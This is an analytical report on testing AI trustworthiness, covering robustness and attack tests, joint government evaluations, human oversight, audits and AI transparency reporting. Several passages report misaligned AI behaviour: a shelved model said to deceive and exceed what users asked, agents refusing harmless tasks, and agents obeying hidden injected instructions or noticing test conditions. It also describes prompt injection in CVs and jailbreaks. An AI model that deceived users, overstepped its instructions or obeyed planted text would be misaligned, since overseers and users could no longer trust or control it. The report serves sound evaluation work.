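The OECD asks for information that lets people who are adversely affected challenge an output. A rejected applicant needs to know at least that a tool ranked her, what it recorded about her and where to send an objection. This information is of little use unless the employer can act on her objection. To do that, the employer needs to have kept the CV as the tool read it, the version of the tool and the ranking it produced, and has to give a member of staff the authority to overturn the result. The OECD covers part of this in its accountability principle, where it asks for traceability so that AI actors can respond to inquiries.

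Model tests have a supporting role here. A member of staff who finds a mistake in an applicant's record can correct it, run the application again and see whether the applicant would have been shortlisted. But benchmarks cannot establish whether an organisation has staff to do this or whether they have time for it.

A process check could confirm that the employer has a complaints policy and a form on its website, but an employer who dismissed every complaint without reading it would also pass. The number of complaints is also hard to interpret. Three complaints from 10,000 rejected applicants could mean that nearly everyone accepted the result, or that hardly anyone knew a machine had been involved.

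Testing the complaints route itself would be more informative. With the employer's agreement, an auditor could submit 50 invented applications in a format that the tool is known to misread, complain about each rejection, and record how many errors the staff correct and how long they take. If the staff correct 45 of the 50 but take six weeks, and the employer fills its vacancies in four, a real applicant's complaint would be upheld too late for them to get the job.

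## Testing robustness, safety and human oversight

Under the OECD's fourth principle, which aims to prevent mistakes, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". If a system still behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override, repair or retire it safely.

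Testers can measure how the hypothetical ranking tool behaves when a CV is full of typing errors or when an applicant tries to cheat, but no test can determine how much risk is unreasonable. If the tool misreads one CV in 200, somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, given what happens to those applicants and how often a human reader would make the same mistake.

In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) have the user of a system specify how accurate it must be and a separate tester check whether it reaches that level. Their example of a user is a clinician, who has to answer to the patient. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the user is the employer, which has less reason to set a high standard because, as with acceptable risk under the AI Act, the applicants bear most of the harm.

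### Changing the input

A robustness test compares a system's results before and after a change that should make no difference. Suppose engineers want to know whether typing errors affect how well a tool reads CVs. They ask the tool a question about each of 500 CVs whose answer they already know, such as whether the applicant has a forklift licence. The tool gets 460 right, or 92%. They then add typing errors to the same CVs, have people check that the correct answers are still the same, and run the tool again. This time it gets 440 right, or 88%, so accuracy fell by 4 percentage points.

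The human check is easy to skip but necessary, because a typing error that turns "12 years" into "2 years" changes the correct answer. The tool would then lose a point for reading the CV correctly.

When accuracy falls by 4 points, more than 4% of answers may have changed. Suppose 30 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If typing errors had no effect on accuracy, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the fall is probably real. But 40 applicants, or 8%, got a different answer, which is twice the net loss of 20 correct answers. Some of those changes may be random, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The engineers should therefore also run the original CVs twice. If 12 answers change without typing errors, the errors probably account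 for only about 28 of the 40.

Researchers can make larger changes in the same way. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated an English benchmark for AI agents into ten other languages. These agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. All seven agents tested did worse in the other languages, by 8.8 to 18.4 points, and larger models did not close the gap. Scores fell more on co-ordinating tools than on quantitative reasoning.

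The researchers relied on machine translation and had human experts validate only part of it, so clumsy wording may explain some of the gap. But they also counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which overstates success for a user who asks only once. The published English score is probably too optimistic for an employer in a country where few applicants write in English, but the employer would need to test in its own language to find out by how much.

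### Hostile input

Attack tests cover deliberate attempts to make the system fail, rather than accidents such as typing errors. Testers write requests that the system should refuse, or put misleading content in the material it reads, and count how often it breaks its rules. For instance, an applicant's file might contain text meant for the ranking software rather than the recruiter. The software passes if it ranks the applicant as it would without that text.

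The testers also need to run harmless files. A tool that rejected every unusual file would resist all the attacks, but it would also reject honest applicants with unusual CVs. A report that gives only the share of attacks resisted would make this tool look excellent.

Averages are less informative in attack tests than in robustness tests, because typing errors occur at some natural rate, whereas attackers look for a weakness and keep using whatever works. If a safeguard fails in 1% of independent attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once, and can then tell others how to do it. A 99% success rate may therefore be good enough for spelling mistakes but poor for attacks. The result also covers only the attacks that the testers thought of, and two testers working for a week will probably find fewer weaknesses than thousands of job applicants.

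### What a clean result proves

Even if the tool never fails in 300 trials, its true failure rate may be above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool with a 1% failure rate would therefore get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence, testers set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

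p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

| Independent trials, no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

If employers use the tool on 200,000 applications a year, a failure rate of 1% would affect 2,000 people. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The 95% figure means that the method sets the limit too low no more than about 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that this tool fails less than 1% of the time.

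The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the tool will face inputs like those in the test, conditions that testers often fail to meet. If the 300 trials consist of 10 CVs in 30 different wordings, and all the versions of a CV tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have closer to 10 independent trials than 300. With no failures in 10 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Similarly, 300 clean results on accountants' CVs in English are no evidence of how the tool will handle nurses' CVs in Hindi. The limit is also a very poor guide to how often the tool will fail under attack, because attackers deliberately choose inputs unlike the ones it handles well.

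This kind of testing largely cannot rule out rare but very serious failures. To show at 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. For such failures, evaluators have to rely more on other evidence, such as limits on what the system is allowed to do.

### Governments testing the same models together

The calculation also assumes that testers can agree on what counts as a failure and how to run the test. Some of the best evidence on whether they can comes from a network of government bodies in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed a new name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network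 refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* and NIST (2026). The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by its British member, UK AISI.

The network has published three joint exercises, all meant mainly to improve testing methods and not to rate models.

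| Exercise | Leaders | What they ran | Models | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Three public benchmarks | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one benchmark |
| June 2025 | Singapore | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 |
| July 2025 | Singapore and UK | 156 agent tasks on fraud and data leaks; 119 cybersecurity challenges | Two unnamed models in each part | 9 for fraud and leaks |

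In the first exercise, three institutes tested the same model on the same school mathematics problems and got scores more than 5 percentage points apart. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to two details: how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long that text could be. After the institutes compared their code and logs, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. With a pass mark of 90%, the model would initially have failed in Singapore and passed in the other two countries.

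The institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in America's. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. All three scores are correct, but the American one is closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the British one to what someone gets from a simple request. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only the American test.

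The second exercise tested safeguards. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses to only about half of these attempts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

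The testers also had an AI model judge the responses, and in six of the ten languages it disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and Telugu, at 15%. In the most common type of disagreement, the response opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the AI judge accepted it. Relying on the AI judge alone would have made the models look safer than they were.

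Translation caused problems that no judge could fix. Canada's team assessed the Cantonese responses as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts written to test malicious use no longer tested it there. The exercise also had few annotators for most languages, and the published results come from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

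The third exercise gave agents simulated tools and tasks in which they could do harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but contained a hidden hostile instruction, and some were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages and the other passed 23%. The two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so evaluators can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount.

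These pass rates reflect more than safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and in some tasks it failed if it could not get its tools to work. Failures on harmless tasks were common, at about 30% in English. An agent could also pass a test containing a hidden instruction by copying the instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as a threat, when a more capable agent might have obeyed it. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Seah and colleagues suggest reporting each type of task separately, which would at least keep readers from confusing incompetent agents with dangerous ones.

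In the cybersecurity part, the testers changed one setting at a time and found, somewhat to their surprise, that most changes made little difference. Neither rewording the agents' instructions nor removing individual tools had a significant effect. One model ran out of its text allowance in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, yet doubling the allowance hardly helped. The choice of benchmark mattered most, but chance also affected the results. On the easier benchmark, the two models solved about half the challenges in some of their ten attempts and failed them in others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide. Together with the first exercise, this suggests that testers cannot predict which details will affect a result and have to vary them to find out.

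Some members also have more control over joint exercises than others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the roles of all ten members and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the published records do not show it running a model in any of the three. They do not show Canada running one either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation, and both countries may have chosen their roles. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the judges. Taking part in these exercises would have given Kenya's government useful experience, but no documented right to rerun the tests if it wanted to check a model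 on its own terms.

The network has since completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and get the best performance out of a model. The Paris Declaration, as published on Government.nl, recognises the network's potential role in making evaluation results more comparable across regions. That would be an improvement, but someone would still have to decide which results are good enough.

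### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made such a decision about its own product in September 2026. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

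OpenAI shelved a new model that had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them, according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The second fault is a particular problem because the model was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, as *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports.

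OpenAI's decision to hold back a new model a few weeks before its planned release shows that a company's own safety standards can affect what it releases. Holding back a model that late is expensive, and a company that treated its safety tests as a formality would probably have released it. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and judged the result. The public statements do not include a score or a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether another developer would have released it.

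OpenAI also decides what happens when a model crosses one of its thresholds. Earlier that month it had released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model, but did not release the other one, which had narrowly missed the threshold. Releasing GPT-6 Astra may well have been reasonable, because a dangerous capability behind good safeguards can pose less risk than a weaker model that deceives its users. Still, a reader who knew only how the two models were rated would probably have expected the opposite decisions.

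Withholding a model from customers does not remove every risk, because its developer can still run it internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Both of the faults that OpenAI described make a system harder for people to supervise. The EU's AI Act deals with supervision in Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

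- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

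Evaluators can test the last two abilities fairly directly. They could press stop while the ranking tool is sending 500 rejection emails and count how many more go out. They could have a recruiter move an applicant from 140th place to 10th, then check whether she is still there after the tool updates its ranking overnight. They could also switch the tool off for a week to see whether the employer can still process applications, because an employer that cannot work without the tool will find it hard to retire it.

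In the Paris Declaration, developers promised to have a way of shutting down the models they control, including those still in training or used only inside the company. But if a developer has published a model's weights and an employer runs a copy on its own computers, the developer cannot shut that copy down, so the employer's own stop procedure matters more.

The first three abilities are about what a person understands and notices. A provider can supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a well-designed screen, but the recruiter may still approve every ranking without checking it. COMPL-AI has no test for human oversight, and Article 14 doesn't say how many errors an overseer should catch.

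### Whether people catch the errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from existing research that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that they can do harm by giving officials a false sense of security and letting agencies and suppliers blame the overseer when an algorithm fails. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Newer experiments, with language models and simulated versions of them, mostly support his pessimism.

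*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) is the study closest to the ranking tool. Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white, black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some participants who considered them poor or unimportant.

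The 90% figure is the extreme case, and it comes from an online study whose participants had no job to fill and no colleague to answer to. Professional recruiters might do better. The result is still troubling because participants chose evenly when they worked alone, and a biased tool stopped them from doing so.

Training alone may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of about 12 points across all six cases. If both groups scored the same on the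 three cases without errors, the difference on the other three was about 23 points.

The study was small and included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether training reduced the problem. It does show that qualified doctors who knew about AI's limits still followed wrong advice often enough to lower their scores. A certificate showing that recruiters had taken a course on automation bias would therefore be weak evidence that they catch errors.

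### Testing the person and the system together

An evaluator has to test the recruiter and the ranking tool together to find out whether oversight works. Suppose the tool decides on 200 applications and gets 20 wrong. A recruiter reviews all 200, corrects 6 of the errors and overturns 9 of the 180 correct decisions. That leaves 14 + 9 = 23 wrong decisions, three more than without the review.

Let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of its errors that the recruiter corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the recruiter overturns. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

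e × c > (1 − e) × f

or, put another way, if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. In the example, e is 10%, so the recruiter would have to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. With c at 30% and f at 5%, she is only six times as likely. If the tool's error rate fell to 1%, the required ratio would rise to 99. The better the tool, the harder it is for a human check to improve on it.

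The formula weights all errors equally, but an employer may not want to. If a wrongful rejection is much worse than an unnecessary interview, a recruiter who corrects a few wrongful rejections but adds several unnecessary interviews may still be worth having. The evaluator should therefore report the two kinds of error separately. Someone still has to decide how many unnecessary interviews are acceptable to prevent one wrongful rejection.

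A good test would compare the tool alone, recruiters alone, and recruiters using the tool. Wilson and colleagues needed the second group to show that biased recommendations made people's choices worse. The evaluator would use old or invented applications with known errors, so that no real applicant loses a job because of the experiment. Singapore's institute, in its post for the network on testing whole systems, recommends realistic test environments and data. For oversight, that has to include recruiters' normal working conditions. A recruiter who has ten minutes for each application and knows that she is being tested will probably catch more errors than one who has 30 seconds and a manager who questions every override.

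How often errors appear also affects how many of them recruiters catch. Recruiters soon learn to look carefully if one decision in ten is wrong, but if only one in a hundred is wrong, they may see dozens of correct decisions in a row and stop checking. An evaluator who plants many errors to save time could therefore overestimate how many the same recruiters would catch in an ordinary month. Planting errors at a realistic rate takes much longer. At 1%, a recruiter has to review 3,000 applications to see 30 errors, and even if she catches them all, her true miss rate could still be almost 10%, by the earlier calculation.

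## Checking accountability through audits, management standards and company reports

Some mistakes will get past both the ranking tool and the recruiter who checks it. Someone has to take responsibility for each mistake, find out whether it affected other applicants, and reconsider anyone the employer wrongly rejected. Accountability covers all of this, and none of it is a property of the model. Two companies could build ranking tools on the same language model and get the same benchmark scores, yet one might correct mistakes within a day while the other never answers complaints.

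The OECD's fifth principle makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles. To that end, they should manage risks and keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable. The principle does not explicitly mention redress for harm. The OECD comes closest in its transparency principle, which calls for giving people the information they need to challenge an output. The EU's expert group listed redress under accountability.

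The OECD's wording makes each AI actor accountable according to its role, which leaves room for dispute when several companies are involved. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant, for example, its maker might blame the employer for uploading poor scans, and the employer might blame the maker for not warning it about them. A contract can settle which of the two pays, but the applicant has never seen it and still needs one of them to take up her complaint.

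Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act mentions accountability without describing it, but the Act's articles are more specific. Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep documentation and logs, and set out in writing which managers and staff are responsible for what.

| Part of accountability | What to ask about the ranking tool | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for the system | Who has to explain a wrongful rejection? | A named person with authority to act; the contract between maker and employer |
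| Keeping records | Can the employer reconstruct last month's ranking? | Stored CVs, tool versions and rankings; a trial reconstruction |
| Managing risk | Does anyone look for faults before applicants complain? | Dated test results and the decisions that followed |
| Putting harm right | Does the employer reconsider people it wrongly rejected? | Past complaints and their outcomes |

Record-keeping is the easiest of these to quantify. De Santis and Esposito, in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, suggest measures such as the completeness of the audit trail, the share of events that the system logs and how long the organisation keeps the logs. These measures are useful, but an employer could log 99% of its decisions without ever reviewing the logs.

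### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The consultancy Elevate Consult notes that any organisation in the world that develops or uses AI can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard published in December 2023.

To get a certificate, the organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, and decide which of the standard's controls it needs. It must also audit itself, correct the problems it finds and have senior managers review the results. Auditors from a certification body then read the documents, interview staff and check a sample of the records. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors normally return every year.

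These auditors check whether the organisation runs its management system as the standard requires. They don't rank 10,000 applicants and compare the results. Suppose the maker of the ranking tool requires engineers to test every new version for bias and a director to approve in writing any version with an impact ratio below 0.8. A new version scores 0.70. The director approves it, noting that a large customer is waiting and that the engineers will look into the problem next quarter. The auditors find that the test result, the signed approval and the follow-up date are all in order. They might well question the director's reasoning, but the company also wrote the criteria for deciding which risks it can accept. It can therefore keep its certificate and sell a tool that it knows may put women at a disadvantage.

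A certificate also has a stated scope, which may be one product or one office. A buyer who sees only the logo on a website cannot tell whether the certificate covers the ranking tool.

Airia, a software vendor, argues that an organisation can have a well-written policy aligned with ISO/IEC 42001 while its AI agents routinely break it, because nothing connects the policy to what the agents do. Managers may also not know about all the AI in use. For example, a recruiter might paste CVs into a public chatbot to save time, creating a hiring system that isn't in any inventory. Airia has an interest in promoting products that deal with such problems, but both seem likely in any large firm.

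Certification still has some value. In the example, the certified company has a test result, a name and a date on file. If a rejected applicant sues, her lawyer can ask for these records, and the director will have to explain the decision. A company with no such system might never have run the test.

### What an ISO/IEC 42005 impact assessment contains

An impact assessment covers one system and the people it may affect, so it is more specific to the product than a management certificate is. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying out these assessments but is not a certification standard.

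The assessment describes the system's purpose and intended uses, reasonably foreseeable misuse, the data, the model, the setting in which people will use the system and the groups it may affect. The assessors then set out the likely benefits and harms, and what the organisation will do about them. De Santis and Esposito divide the process into four phases: identification, analysis, risk assessment, and mitigation and monitoring. For the ranking tool, assessors might identify applicants with career breaks as a group at risk, work out how the tool treats employment gaps, and judge how many people it would wrongly reject. They might then change the tool and check the rejections again every three months.

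De Santis and Esposito compare the ISO standard with the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. They find the standard stronger on procedure and on monitoring throughout a system's life, but covering legal redress only marginally. The form they drew up for the EU assessment has a space for appeal mechanisms and ends with a choice between "acceptable", "acceptable with conditions" and "unacceptable". But the duty in Article 27 falls mainly on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services, so an ordinary private employer with a ranking tool would not usually have to fill in such a form.

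Audits, management standards and company reports are weakest on redress, which matters most to a wrongly rejected applicant. This is probably because an organisation can write a risk register by itself and show it to an auditor within a week, but can show that it puts harm right only after people have complained.

### New York City's audit law for hiring tools

New York City adopted a more demanding rule that makes outside testing compulsory and the results public. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The council passed the measure, Local Law 144, in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023.

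According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the latest results where people can easily find it on the employer's website, and notify candidates in New York City. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

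The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't even require employers to meet the four-fifths rule. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under discrimination law. The council was relying on publicity to change employers' behaviour.

The calculation is simple for a tool that either selects people or doesn't. For a tool that scores them, the city's rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it doesn't account for how scores are spread above and below the median.

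An example illustrates their objection. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 people score 80 or more and the rest score 40 or less. In group B, 50 people score between 60 and 70 and the rest score 40 or less. Half of each group scores above the overall median, so the ratio is a perfect 1.0. But an employer who interviews only the 50 highest scorers will interview nobody from group B.

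The city left much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it. They also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or how to interpret the evidence. Two auditors could therefore examine the same ranking tool and publish different ratios without either making a mistake.

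In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the law's problems. Both work for Eticas, a company that built software for these audits. The second problem is more serious for applicants, because the law covers only sex and race or ethnicity. A tool that rejected everyone over 60, or everyone who mentioned a hearing impairment, could still have ratios of 1.0 for every group the law covers.

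### Why 18 audits among 391 employers are hard to interpret

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months.

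Wright and colleagues warn against concluding that about 95% of the 391 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it is "used to substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. Under the city's rules, a score counts as substantial assistance if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight can therefore decide that the law does not apply.

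An employer without a published audit may therefore use no such tool, use one that it considers exempt, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit from an employer's website doesn't show whether the employer is complying.

The employers' discretion probably distorts the published results too. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason to reconsider whether its recruiters really rely on the tool, while one with a ratio of 0.95 has little reason to hide its result. If many employers reason this way, published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

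Applicants seem to have got little from the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests consumer products, worked on the study with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society.

### The state's review of the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department handled complaints inadequately and had trouble identifying violations, particularly where employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit.

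According to AI Audits USA, a website that collects statistics on the law, the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, but the gap is too wide for the city's count to be a useful guide to how many employers obey the law.

The Comptroller's review also shows why a system that relies on complaints was bound to struggle. An applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has no reason to complain about a missing audit, so employers that disclose nothing are the most likely to escape notice.

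The city has promised to improve its enforcement, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to prepare for stricter enforcement. The law is still in force, and *Designing for Ethical AI*, a paper from August 2026, describes the same yearly audit, published summary and penalties. For an employer that uses the hypothetical ranking tool in New York, the legal requirements are much the same as in 2023, but ignoring them has become riskier.

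### The first round of HAIP reports

The Hiroshima AI Process, or HAIP, relies on companies to describe their own practices. The G7 governments asked the OECD for a way to follow up their voluntary code of conduct, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a public reporting framework. Its first version had 39 questions under seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and keeping information secure
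- reporting on what advanced systems can and cannot do
- governing the organisation and handling incidents
- marking and tracing AI-generated content
- research on safety and risks to society
- using AI for human and global interests

Any organisation based in an eligible country could take part if it developed or deployed advanced AI. By late November 2025, 24 had done so, and the Indian company Infosys became the 25th at the end of December. The first 24 included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, as well as several telecommunications companies, three firms with fewer than ten employees and a South Korean school.

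*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, is the most thorough examination of these 24 reports. It also includes a survey of 110 people who work on AI and interviews with some of the people who designed or used the framework. Google, Microsoft and Amazon submitted reports and also donate to Brookings. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings, and the study is critical enough to make that believable.

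The reports ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, and half of the organisations used 17 pages or fewer. Anthropic's report was 10 pages and the school's was 14, according to the list in Bogen and colleagues' appendix. Length is a poor measure of quality because about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to documents elsewhere. Relying on links also means that if a company rewrites a linked page, nobody can tell later what it was reporting in 2025.

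The organisations' reports also differed in scope and perspective. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. A customer comparing how two suppliers test for bias might find a policy statement in one report and an account of a single model in the other.

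Much of the vagueness came from the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites the answer yes. On privacy, companies tended to reply that they had policies but said little about what those policies involved. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out.

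A sentence such as "we test our systems for bias before release" could therefore describe a ten-person team with a veto over releases, or a pilot scheme that starts next year. Bogen and colleagues found the answers high-level and hard to verify, even the relatively detailed ones. Some developers of general-purpose models gave less detail than smaller firms, although they had the staff to answer fully, and pointed readers to documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny prefer to manage what they disclose. This seems likely, but a company that has already published a 100-page account of its model may also see no need to repeat it.

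### What the organisations got out of reporting

OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises an analysis of the first 20 reports, describes benefits that several participating organisations had not expected. Preparing a report made them clarify who was responsible for what and got technical, legal and executive staff talking to each other. It also let them compare their practices with those of their peers.

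OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants. Many companies valued the work of preparing the report as much as the published result. Some wrote mainly for governments, and others for business customers, the public or their own employees. These different audiences help explain why the reports are so hard to compare.

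These benefits are plausible and bear directly on accountability. If a company discovers while filling in a form that nobody is in charge of incidents, and appoints someone, filling in the form has done some good even if no outsider reads it. But the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part and described their own experience, and none of it measures whether their AI systems became safer or fairer.

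At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, researchers presented a draft system for scoring the companies' reports. Several participants objected strongly, saying it would discourage companies from taking part and turn openness into a show. According to the OECD's summary, a ranking could also penalise companies for being honest.

The objection is convincing against bad scoring, but it doesn't justify having no comparison at all. Suppose one company reports that its testers found 40 serious faults and that engineers have fixed 31, while another reports only that it "conducts rigorous testing". A careless scoring system would mark the first company down for its nine remaining faults. A better one would give it credit for publishing the figures, much as the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives points for disclosure whatever the disclosure reveals.

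### Version 2.0 and its first 31 reports

The OECD launched a second version in Paris on 28 May 2026. It has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, so a company that only uses AI no longer has to write "not applicable" under model training. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for an explanation, according to *Inside AI risk management*. Readers can now count how many organisations report a practice, which was difficult when every answer was free text. The new version also has questions on AI agents.

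More than 50 organisations had pledged to report by the time of the launch (OECD, 2026). The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, and its public list had 35 by 19 November. Fewer than half of the organisations that had pledged were on the list. Mistral AI, Capgemini, SoftBank, Zalando and Amazon were among those missing. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time and will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

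The list includes only 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, although the OECD expects a report every 12 months. But the new version attracted many newcomers. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no participants in 2025. Neither Meta nor xAI appears in either round.

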